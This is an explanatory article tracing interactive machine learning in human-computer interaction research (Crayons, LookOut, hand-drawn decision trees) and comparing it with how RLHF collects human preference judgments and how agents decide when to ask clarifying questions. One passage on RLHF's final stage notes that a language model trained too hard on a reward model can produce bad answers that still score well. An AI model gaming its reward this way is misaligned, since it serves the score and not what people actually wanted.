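# Interactive machine learning in human-computer interaction research before 2017, and what human-feedback training of language models took from it

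## What interactive machine learning is and how RLHF collects human judgments

Interactive machine learning trains a model in quick cycles. A person gives the system some input, looks at what the updated model does, and corrects it. Researchers in human-computer interaction built and tested such systems from the early 2000s on, mostly for people with no training in machine learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a later method that also depends on human judgments but gives the people who make them a very different role. Developers of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, use RLHF to train a model toward the answers that people prefer.

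### Classifiers, features and labels

A junk email filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each item to a category, in this case "spam" or "wanted". It uses features, which are measurable properties of the item, such as the number of links in a message or whether the sender is in the owner's address book. Building the classifier requires a training set, a collection of past messages that each have a label, the category a person judged correct.

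A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that connects the features to the labels. A simple rule might give a message two points for an unknown sender, add one point for each link, subtract three if the message answers an earlier one, and send anything that scores three or more to the junk folder. The points and the threshold make up the model, and training means adjusting them until the rule reproduces the labels as well as it can. Under this rule, a message with two links from a new colleague whose address is unknown scores four and goes to junk. The owner can retrieve it and mark it as wanted, which adds a labeled example to the training set.

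Even this small task involves decisions that only the owner can make. A shop's weekly newsletter is spam to one reader and welcome to another. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues point out in *Power to the People* (2014) that letting spam through usually does less harm than hiding a real message. Some labels also take much more work than others. People flag spam as part of clearing their inboxes, but a linguist can need ten minutes to annotate the words in one minute of speech, and nearly seven hours to annotate its individual sounds, according to Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2010).

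### The traditional workflow and the interactive one

In the traditional machine learning workflow, a specialist collects data, chooses features, picks a learning algorithm, tunes its settings and measures the result, then repeats many of these steps. The end user, the person who wants the trained model for their own purpose, supplies data, answers questions about the subject and comments on the outcome, but can change the model only through the specialist.

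Amershi and colleagues illustrate this with a project in which Rich Caruana and other machine-learning specialists worked with biochemists on a taxonomy of proteins. The specialists used clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar items without predefined categories. They brought the clusters to a meeting, where the biochemists said which proteins did or did not belong together and which clusters were too small. The specialists turned these criticisms into constraints, adjusted the settings and computed new clusters for the next meeting. Frustrated with the pace, Caruana's team then wrote algorithms to let people add constraints and look through many alternative groupings in one sitting.

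A project leader recalled this story in a 2013 workshop talk and gave no measurement of the time saved. It still illustrates the problem well, because the biochemists could recognise a bad cluster but had to wait for another meeting to find out what their objection had changed.

Interactive machine learning shortens the wait between a person's feedback and the updated model. Amershi and colleagues describe its updates as rapid (the model changes immediately after the person's input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (the change is small). In a traditional cycle, the specialist may have changed the features, algorithm and settings all at once, so the new model can behave very differently from the old one, and the end user is unlikely to be able to trace a difference to any one comment. With small, immediate updates, someone who marks a newsletter as wanted can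 see which other messages also leave the junk folder, and can correct the filter again if it releases too many. The example that later researchers cite most often is Crayons, a 2003 system in which users trained an image classifier by painting on pictures.

Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, call this a loop of "set-and-check". They add that training a model in one batch on all the labels from such a session would produce the same model, but the labels would not exist without the session, because seeing the model's current behaviour prompts the person to supply them. Interactive training therefore helps when people do not know exactly what they want at the outset, or when nobody can collect the labels beforehand.

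Definitions of interactive machine learning differ in what they include. Amershi and colleagues count the recommendations on Amazon and Netflix as perhaps the most familiar examples. Dudley and Kristensson accept recommender systems as a form of interactive machine learning but leave them out of their survey of applications, because most of the interaction captures data and many users may not know that an algorithm is learning from them. Knox, in the university course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, requires that the person observe the result of learning and provide input with the intention of teaching. RLHF labelers usually intend to teach, but they may not observe the result.

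Fast cycles don't guarantee a good model, either. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer studied people who adjusted the features of a classifier that sorts text by sentiment. In experiments with human subjects and in computer simulations, these adjustments did not improve the model on average. They could even make it worse through overfitting, because people who fix the errors they can see may fit the model so closely to those examples that it does worse on new ones.

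### Active learning and the oracle

Machine-learning researchers had their own method for reducing the amount of labeling, called active learning. The learning algorithm chooses which examples a person should label, and each request for a label is called a query. A common strategy is to query the examples the current model is least certain about. For the email filter, those are the messages whose scores fall close to the threshold.

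Settles shows the possible gain with an artificial set of 400 points in two overlapping groups. A classifier trained on the labels of 30 randomly chosen points sorted 70% of the remaining points correctly, while one trained on the labels of 30 points chosen by uncertainty reached 90%. The gap after 30 labels was smaller on a more realistic task, telling baseball messages from hockey messages in online discussion groups, where choosing by uncertainty reached 81% and choosing at random reached 73%.

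In active learning, the algorithm picks the examples. An interactive machine learning system may use the same selection strategies, but Dudley and Kristensson hold that it must also let the user choose examples.

Active learning also idealises the person who supplies the labels. Researchers call this person an oracle and conventionally assume that the oracle answers every query correctly, consistently and without tiring. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) separate the usual picture into distinct assumptions: every item has a single true label, the oracle supplies that label without error, and all items are equally difficult or costly to label. The first assumption already fails for the newsletter, since two readers can label it differently without either being mistaken.

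Active learning researchers have long known that oracles, the annotators who supply labels, can be wrong and that labeling costs vary. Settles covered these problems in separate sections in 2010. But studies of imperfect oracles typically simulate them with other machine-learning models, according to *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026). That paper instead tested eight common techniques on labels from real annotators, who sometimes gave wrong answers or declined to answer.

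### RLHF in three steps

Sorting email has right answers, at least for a given owner, but good writing is harder to define. If a user asks a language model for a polite note declining an invitation, few people could list the features of a good note, but most could read two notes and pick the better one. RLHF relies on this ability to compare. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied it to video games and simulated robots in 2017. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train the language model InstructGPT on a wide range of written requests. OpenAI then used nearly the same method for ChatGPT.

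First, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a labeler, a person whose judgments are used as training data, says which are better. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

Next, the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, or score. The usual link between scores and comparisons is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

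P(a labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers labelers preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of five has no meaning by itself. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

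Finally, the developers use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from trial and reward, makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what labelers like, so too much training on its scores can produce bad answers that still score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted far from its starting point. Labelers take no part in this stage, and the about 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried no human judgments.

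Accounts count the steps differently. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts one stage earlier, with training the model to follow instructions by imitating good examples, and treats the comparisons and the reward model as a single step. The book also describes RLHF as now one part of a larger process called post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. AI systems supply some of the comparisons too, and the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is not public.

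### Whose goal the labeler serves, and what the labeler sees

Someone who trains a filter for their own inbox teaches it their own preferences, whereas an RLHF labeler usually judges on behalf of someone else. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, but about 40 contractors judged the responses, and they had to infer from the prompt alone what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this inference could differ from what the user intended. The researchers also wrote the labeling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so each judgment partly reflected their preferences.

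In some products, the person who wrote the prompt also makes the judgment. ChatGPT has sometimes shown a user two answers and asked which is better, and image generators such as Midjourney record which of several pictures a user selects. But Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and that whether a company trains on its users' choices or only uses them to evaluate models depends on the application.

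Labelers also seldom see the model change. The steps can repeat, with people comparing answers from the newest model each time, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved answers from models that had learned only from written examples, before any reinforcement learning. Lambert describes a typical purchase of preference data as a contract of about six weeks with weekly deliveries, in which the developers hope to see the data improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

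The delay can hide mistakes. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length when a question had a plain answer. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. They suspected that labelers therefore favoured hedging and that the reward model learned this preference, but they did not test the explanation. If it is right, a person who checks the model after each adjustment would have a chance to notice this sort of overcorrection and undo it.

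The timing of RLHF therefore looks more like that of the biochemists' meetings than that of the interactive systems meant to replace them. The biochemists were somewhat better placed than RLHF labelers, because the taxonomy was for their own use and they saw the next set of clusters. Some of this difference from interactive systems is hard to avoid. A language model serves many people, so no single person's corrections should steer it, and retraining one takes far more computation than updating an email filter. It is less clear that the design of the labeler's task had to receive so little study. Lambert calls designing interfaces for collecting preferences "more of an art than a science". Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that pairwise comparison is a very limited way to give feedback and that applications of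 human feedback often disregard human factors, which were the main subject of the earlier research.

The two lines of work were connected. Lambert names TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions as it learned, as one of the first with an approach similar to modern RLHF, and its designer, W. Bradley Knox, later co-wrote *Power to the People*. However, similarities between the two are weak evidence of influence, because any group that asks people to judge a model's output will find that they get tired and judge inconsistently. The remaining question for each of the older research's ideas about interfaces and workflow is whether the developers of RLHF inherited it, reached it independently or passed it over, and whether passing it over caused problems.

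## Deciding when a system should act, ask or wait, from 1999

In active learning, an oracle answers every query, so the learner only has to choose what to ask. But someone reading email at work may be busy, not want help or find the question a nuisance. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out a rule for deciding whether a system should act, ask first or wait, by weighing the help it could give against that nuisance. An interface is mixed-initiative when either the person or the system may take the next step.

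### Agents, direct manipulation and LookOut

Horvitz was responding to a dispute over how much software should do on its own initiative. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory built agents that learned a user's habits from observation and feedback and then took over routine tasks. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland wanted designers to concentrate on direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. Dragging a file into a folder is an example. The two debated in 1997 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The case for Shneiderman's side, as given in a press release from CHI (1997), was that direct manipulation had solved difficult interface problems for two decades and that it suits people who want control and a sense of accomplishment better than autonomous agents do.

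In "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces", Eric Horvitz argued for combining automated agents with interfaces that users control directly. Automation could save people effort, but the agents of the time often misjudged what users wanted, acted at bad moments and gave users little opportunity to direct them or correct their results. Horvitz proposed 12 principles for avoiding these problems and illustrated them with LookOut, a calendar assistant for Microsoft Outlook.

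When a user opened an email, LookOut's text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule a meeting. Horvitz's team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If LookOut acted, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could edit and save.

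Much of the design concerned what happened when the guess was wrong. If a message gave no definite time, LookOut showed the most likely week and left the user to pick the hour. Users who didn't want help could say "go away" or close the message, and if LookOut had failed to help, they could click an icon to start it. Horvitz also recommended that systems remember recent interactions so that users could refer back to them.

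Timing also mattered, because an offer that arrives while someone is still reading distracts them. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the scheduling tools. This time grew with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut used the curve to decide how long to wait before making an offer.

LookOut kept learning without asking users for labels. If a user opened the calendar within a set time after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example. This took no extra work from the user, but someone who wrote the meeting in a paper diary would have supplied a misleading label.

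### The threshold for acting

Horvitz's rule starts from four possible outcomes. The user either wants the calendar or does not, and the system either acts or waits. Each outcome has a utility, a number from zero to one for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the expected utilities are

acting: p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted)

waiting: p × U(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(wait, unwanted)

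Only two differences matter for the choice. Call a the gain from acting when the user wants the calendar, U(act, wanted) − U(wait, wanted). Call b the loss from acting when the user does not, U(wait, unwanted) − U(act, unwanted). Acting is better when p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to

p > b / (a + b)

If the gain from a wanted action equals the loss from an unwanted one, the system should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above 50%. If opening an unwanted calendar is three times as bad as failing to open a wanted one, the threshold rises to 75%.

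The threshold also depends on circumstances. A user who is concentrating on another task loses more from an unwanted window, so LookOut should need a higher probability before it acts. A larger screen lowers the threshold, because the window covers less of the user's work. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because a hurried user loses more when help fails to appear.

### Asking as a third option

The system can also ask whether the user wants the calendar. Horvitz gave no numbers, but the following utilities show how the calculation works.

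| Option | User wants the calendar | User does not want it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 + 0.05p |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |

If the system can only act or wait, a is 1 and b is 0.75, so it should act above 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. Being able to ask changes this, because an accurate answer lets the system avoid both bad outcomes. It opens the calendar after a "yes" and does nothing after a "no". Either result would be worth 1, but the interruption lowers the value by 0.2 or 0.25.

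Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − p = 0.75 + 0.05p, which gives p ≈ 0.24. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.75 + 0.05p = 0.25 + 0.75p, which gives p ≈ 0.71. The system should therefore wait below 0.24, ask between 0.24 and 0.71, and act above 0.71. At p = 0.5, for example, asking is worth 0.775, acting 0.625 and waiting 0.5.

The LookOut calculation differs from asking about whatever the classifier is least sure about. Suppose a larger screen raises the utility of showing an unwanted calendar from 0.25 to 0.6. The system should now act whenever the probability that the user wants the calendar is above 43%, so it would no longer ask about a message at 50%, even though it is as uncertain as before. Learners that ask for training labels face a related choice. Researchers tested a robot called Simon with several rules for when to ask, and the 2017 RLHF system asked for comparisons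 on which several reward models disagreed. The answers to such questions are also useful for later decisions, a benefit the LookOut calculation leaves out.

### What the thresholds leave out

LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Most people would probably find the thresholds easier, but setting one still implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Someone who wants a system to act rather than wait only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 90% is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a missed one. Horvitz reported no experiment on whether the defaults suited users, or on whether people scheduled meetings faster or more happily with LookOut than without it.

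The probability has to be accurate too. If only half of the messages that LookOut scores at 75% call for the calendar, it will act on them when it should ask.

The calculation also treats each message separately, although annoyance builds up with repeated questions. If this annoyance lowers both utilities of asking by 0.1, the range in which the system should ask shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.57. If it lowers them by 0.2, the range disappears. Horvitz allowed utilities to vary with context, so a designer could make them depend on the number of recent questions, but the paper gives no formula for this.

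Users may also stop answering. Horvitz wanted LookOut to have the manner of an "intuitive, courteous butler". How long it waited for a reply depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted help, and it waited longer if its microphone picked up a "hmm". If no reply came, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. This limits the disturbance, but the user has still been interrupted and the system has learned little, since a silent user may be either busy or uninterested. Suppose half of the questions get no reply, and users who wanted the calendar then go without it. The utility of asking those users falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and asking is the best option only when the probability that the user wants the calendar is between about 0.38 and 0.45.

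### Clarifying questions from language-model agents

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, face the same choice. A user who asks an agent to book a flight to London might not mention a budget or departure time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate the probability of each thing the user might mean and predict how much an answer would improve its final action. The agent asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

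The same reasoning reproduces the thresholds for LookOut. At 50%, the best action without an answer is worth 0.625 and the best action with an accurate answer is worth 1. The answer is therefore worth 0.375, which is more than the average loss of 0.225 from interrupting the user. At 90%, the answer is worth only 0.075, so the system should act without asking.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as every alternative, including confidence thresholds tuned for each task. One test with Gemini 2.5 Flash mixed animal guessing, where a correct answer earned one point, with diagnosis, where it earned ten. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.2, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never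 asked scored zero. With accurate estimates, the method should not score lower on average than an agent that never asks, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers to its questions. Its probabilities were indeed less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) added a penalty to the calculation of whether to ask, which grows each time an agent asks about the same detail. The resulting agent covered 7–39% more of what ambiguous tasks required than other methods did, and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. But the formula values an answer only by how much it raises the chance of choosing the correct tool call, so a mistaken stock trade counts no more than a mistaken edit to a document.

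An agent can sometimes learn as much by acting and letting the user correct it as by asking. The REVOIR method, from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), compares the two options. In a household planning test without corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When simulated users could correct answers in a separate question-answering test, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. This fits Horvitz's advice to limit the harm of wrong guesses, since an agent can act with less certainty when the user can easily correct it.

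Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models set to reason for longer generally asked for fewer clarifications, and apparently spent the extra effort on answering the request as it stood.

These methods use expected-utility reasoning, which need not have come from research on interfaces. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information and an earlier textbook on decision theory, but not Horvitz. Horvitz had applied the same general theory, so a common source is enough to explain the resemblance.

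### Limited attention and late questions

Research on the burden on users is more directly connected to the 1999 paper. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the principle that an agent must weigh the benefit of asking against the burden of interrupting. The study scored that burden by adding a penalty for every question, with a larger penalty for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. Two people then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the pairs where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher burden score more tiring.

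Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to one, two or three questions per customer-service task. These limits reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. The models kept 86–94% of their task score, but this overstates how well they did under the limits, because they could earn much of the score without asking anything. They kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking. Telling the models to ask sparingly, without setting a limit, reduced the demand on attention by 16%.

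In this study, a value-of-information rule adapted from Dong and colleagues did worse than a simple limit. It did not reduce the demand on the user's attention, and it slightly lowered the task score. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the adaptation measured how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs and did not directly estimate how much the answer would improve the outcome.

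Memory helped, as Horvitz's principles would suggest. An agent that checked each proposed question against the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13%, with little loss of score. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well personal agents remember users' preferences about interaction, also cites Horvitz. GPT-5.5 played the users in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so the results don't show whether real users would lose patience and stop replying.

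In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), who also cite Horvitz, present a mathematical model in which several agents share one person, who is often unavailable and answers at most one question at a time. The model assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, answering and waiting. An agent can keep working after it asks, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, so an agent with other work to do may do better to ask early. The best question to answer first depends on all the others in the queue, so scoring each agent separately does not always give the best order. A policy that estimated how pairs of tasks would delay each other reduced penalties by 18–31% on average in 864 synthetic cases, compared with three standard rules. The model still assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

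Questions can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, left information out of an agent's instructions and supplied it at different points in the work. On one set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time if they never received the missing information, 78% if they received it a tenth of the way through, and 50% if they received it 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped. Missing details about which data to use were still worth supplying until about halfway through.

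When the same researchers let models decide when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, too late to help much with an unclear goal. Some newer models gain more from fewer questions. On telecom support tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra gained 31.9 points from an average of 1.6 questions, while the older GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from 5.7 questions.

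Even when a system is nearly certain what a user wants, it may not be justified in acting. LookOut drafted an appointment for the user to save, whereas an agent may be able to send money or delete files. *Proactive Service Agents*, a 2026 survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues, builds on mixed-initiative research and treats the choice between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as a single decision based on expected value. It adds a separate record of what the user has authorised. Only verified consent can change that record, so an agent cannot infer permission from the user's past behaviour.

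People adjust how much they let an agent do as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

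## The Crayons system and the cycle of training, viewing and correcting, 2001 to 2003

LookOut learned from what its users were already doing, so they never had to think about its classifier. In *Interactive machine learning: letting users build classifiers* (2001), Malcolm Ware and colleagues at the University of Waikato in New Zealand instead had people build the classifier themselves. Two years later, a system called Crayons had people paint examples and corrections onto pictures, and an algorithm used these to build a classifier within seconds.

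### Drawing a decision tree by hand

Ware's users built decision trees, which sort an item through a series of tests, where the result of each test determines the next. For email, the first test might check whether the sender is in the owner's address book, and the next might count the links in messages from strangers. An algorithm that builds such a tree automatically usually picks one feature and one threshold for each test.

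In the Waikato tool, the user chose two features as the axes of a scatter plot of the data. Drawing a polygon around some of the points split the data into the items inside and outside it, and the user could split each part again on a different plot. In *userClassifier*, Ware's package for the machine-learning software Weka, users can also hand any branch of the resulting tree to a learning algorithm.

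In experiments on real data, people often built good classifiers without help from an algorithm, even when they were not experts in the subject. Some matched those built by the best learning algorithms of the time. Ware and colleagues found that users did well when a few features were enough to predict the category, but standard algorithms did better when many features mattered in combination.

A plot of two features can hide such combinations completely. Suppose an item belongs to the first category if an odd number of its three yes-or-no features are "yes", and to the second otherwise. If all combinations are equally common, every corner of every two-feature plot contains equal numbers from both categories, because the third feature determines which category an item in that corner belongs to. The user therefore sees no boundary to draw in any of these plots.

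Ware and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which an "expert user" with background knowledge built a much more accurate model than the automatic algorithms did. The example shows that knowledge can make up for something the algorithms miss in the data, but it was designed for that purpose, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. They also thought people would generally find small trees defined by experts easier to understand.

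In their 2000 working paper, the Waikato group named a "symbiosis" between user and algorithm as the next challenge. Their own tool left the user to find both the relevant features and the boundary between categories, which is hard when there are hundreds of features, as in image recognition.

### Painting a classifier

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University presented Crayons in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003). They wanted designers to be able to build interfaces that use a camera to follow, for example, a hand or the spot from a laser pointer. Anyone can point to the hand in a picture, but writing a program that does so is much harder because lighting varies, cheap cameras add noise and other objects have similar colours. In Fails and Olsen's experience, adjusting such a program manually could take weeks or months.

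A designer using Crayons loads some pictures and names the categories, such as "skin" and "background". Each category gets a crayon with its own colour. The designer paints a few strokes on a hand and a few on the background, then asks for a classifier. Crayons trains one on the painted pixels, classifies every pixel in the picture with it and lays the result over the image in transparent colour. The designer paints over any mistakes, requests a new classifier and looks again. Fails and Olsen called this the "paint, view, correct" loop.

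One of their examples shows that a round of training can create new mistakes as well as fix old ones, so a single round of correction may not be enough. The first classifier, trained on very little paint, labeled too much of the picture as background. The designer painted more skin where the classifier had missed it. The second classifier found most of the hand but also labeled parts of the background as skin, and the designer had to correct those too. In the 2017 RLHF experiments, feedback likewise had to continue during training.

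Other researchers had already let people train classifiers by marking up images. Fails and Olsen named the Visual Apprentice, a tool for finding particular kinds of scene in video, as the closest earlier work, but it lacked interactive feedback from the classifier. In a companion paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), they presented training, viewing and correcting as a general model, with Crayons as one example. CueFlik later used a similar cycle for image search, and Wekinator used one for musical instruments.

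Knox, who designed TAMER, used the hand example as the first illustration of interactive machine learning in the university course slides. The slides were made after Knox's doctoral work on learning from human reward, so they show that Knox knew Crayons by then, but not that Crayons influenced TAMER.

### From painted pixels to a decision tree

Crayons computes about 175 features for each pixel. It starts with the pixel's red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness values. These six values cannot distinguish a red laser spot from a red shirt, because pixels in both may have the same colour. Crayons therefore adds the same measurements for the eight neighbouring pixels and for larger surrounding squares, up to 27 pixels wide. These help because a laser spot is bright at the centre and darker a few pixels away, while the shirt is red throughout.

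Adding up all 729 pixels in a 27-by-27 square, for every pixel in an image, would take too long. Crayons used a shortcut known as the integral image. For each position, the computer stores the sum of all values above it and to its left, including its own. The total for any rectangle then takes only four stored numbers:

total = S(bottom right) − S(top right) − S(bottom left) + S(top left)

"Bottom" and "right" are the rectangle's last row and column, while "top" and "left" are the row just above it and the column just before it. The first term covers the rectangle and everything above and to the left of it. The next two terms subtract the extra areas, and the last adds back the corner that both subtracted.

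The algorithm then builds a decision tree from the painted pixels. For each feature, it looks for a threshold that separates the categories well, and it uses the feature that separates them best for the first test. It repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. It measures separation by impurity, which is zero when a group contains only one category. A common measure of impurity is the chance that two random draws from the group belong to different categories. If a group contains 50 skin pixels and 50 background pixels, this chance is 50%. A test that splits them into one group with 45 skin and five background pixels, and another with the reverse, reduces the chance to 18% in each group.

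Choosing tests this way also selects the features, so the designer does not have to know that they exist. Fails and Olsen expected a typical problem to need between three and 15 features, and the tree never uses the others.

### Why the algorithm had to suit the interface

Fails and Olsen argued that a new classifier had to appear within one to three seconds. If training took minutes, the work would no longer be interactive and the designer would lose concentration. They contrasted this with the usual assumptions in machine learning at the time, which were that a specialist chooses a small set of features, that training data is scarce, and that training can take days.

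Crayons reversed all of these. The designer chose no features, so the algorithm had to handle all 175. Training data was plentiful, because each stroke of paint labelled many pixels. Twenty pictures of 320 by 240 pixels contain about 1.5 million pixels, but designers painted only around 100,000 of them, because they painted only where a correction was needed. Neighbouring pixels in one stroke often look almost the same, so these examples are less varied than one would expect from their number.

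The finished classifier also had to process a whole picture in under a quarter of a second to follow movement. This ruled out the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies an item by finding the most similar training examples. In its simplest form, the method would compare each of the 76,800 pixels in a picture with 100,000 painted ones, which is 7.7 billion comparisons. Fails and Olsen also rejected neural networks and boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, because both took far too long to train.

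Even an ordinary decision tree was too slow to train. Finding the best threshold meant checking every value of every feature, or 30 million values for 200,000 examples with 150 features. Fails and Olsen therefore limited the search to the middle fifth of each feature's values. This saved time and kept the two groups after each test roughly equal in size. With equal groups, about 17 tests in a row are enough to separate 100,000 examples, so the tree can classify a picture with about 1.3 million tests.

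The shortcut can miss a much better threshold. If laser pixels make up 5% of the painted examples and are brighter than all the others, one threshold near the top of the brightness range would separate them perfectly from the rest. The restricted search cannot select that threshold, so it needs several tests to separate the same pixels.

Fails and Olsen compared this restricted method with a search of all possible thresholds. They reported that the results were "comparable" and the trees much shallower, but gave no accuracy figures. They also conceded that the restricted trees were of lower quality and learned less well. They argued that designers would still reach a good classifier sooner, because a faster algorithm, even a weaker one, would let them make corrections more often.

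This trade-off works only while someone is there to make corrections. Once a designer exports the classifier to a program that runs on live video, it has to handle images that nobody has painted. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen wrote that the classifier's goal was "not to predict the designer's intent into new situations" but to reflect the examples quickly. In the companion paper, they instead required the classifier to generalise well, in a passage that Knox's slides reproduce.

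Fails and Olsen offered two remedies. A designer who found a failure in use could load a picture of it and paint a correction. After the session, developers could also use the painted pixels and the classifications the designer had approved to train a more efficient and robust classifier, taking as long as they needed. With the second remedy, training has to be fast only while a person is labeling. RLHF developers also train slowly on stored judgments, but their labelers usually have no quickly trained model to look at while they work.

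### Five users and four tasks

To test Crayons, Fails and Olsen chose four problems that they had solved by conventional programming. They labeled every pixel in a set of training pictures by hand, then gave the problems to five people after brief instruction. A special version of Crayons compared each new classifier's output with the hand labels, and a person finished a problem when 98% of pixels matched.

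| Object to find | Fastest (min:sec) | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 7:00 | 5:20 |
| Paper cards on a table | 1:25 | 3:35 | 2:30 |
| Robot car on a carpet | 0:27 | 1:28 | 1:02 |
| Laser spot | 0:11 | 1:56 | 0:39 |

Fails and Olsen estimated that this was at least a thousand times faster than programming by hand, but they did not time any programmers, and they acknowledged that five people were too few for statistical significance. A thousand times the average time for the skin task is about 89 hours, or roughly two working weeks. That fits their own experience but would be too high for a task that a programmer could finish in a day or two.

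The 98% target is also less demanding than it sounds. In a picture of 76,800 pixels, 2% is 1,536 pixels, or a square about 39 pixels wide. A laser spot is probably smaller than that, in which case a classifier could pass by labeling the entire picture as background, though users could presumably see that the spot was unmarked. Because the hand-labeled pictures were also the training pictures, the times show how fast people could fit a classifier to those pictures, not how well it worked on others.

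People who painted a little, trained a classifier and then corrected it finished sooner than those who painted a lot between rounds. Trying to predict what the algorithm would need also took longer than running it. The users chose their own approach, so some of this difference may come from the people rather than the approach. Four of the five said they had mainly watched which pixels the classifier got right and wrong. Some painted carelessly but still reached the target.

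### Choosing examples by looking for mistakes

Painting over visible mistakes resembles active learning in that new labels go where the current model seems to need them, but here a person chooses the examples. A query based on uncertainty would miss a mistake the classifier is confident about, such as a cardboard box labeled as skin, while a person looking at the picture would notice it immediately. An RLHF labeler who receives two answers to compare can't look for mistakes in this way.

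However, a person can correct only the mistakes they see. Fails and Olsen advised designers of a skin tracker to include pictures of people with a variety of skin colours. If a designer leaves out some skin colours, the overlay may look perfect on every loaded picture while the classifier still fails for people with those colours.

Correcting mistakes also makes the training set unrepresentative. A designer who keeps adding skin where the classifier missed it raises the share of skin among the examples, which can lead the next classifier to find skin where there is none. This may be what happened in the example with the hand. Wu and colleagues found that people's quick adjustments to a text classifier could cause overfitting, and they saw consistent problems with new data across datasets, learning algorithms and training set sizes.

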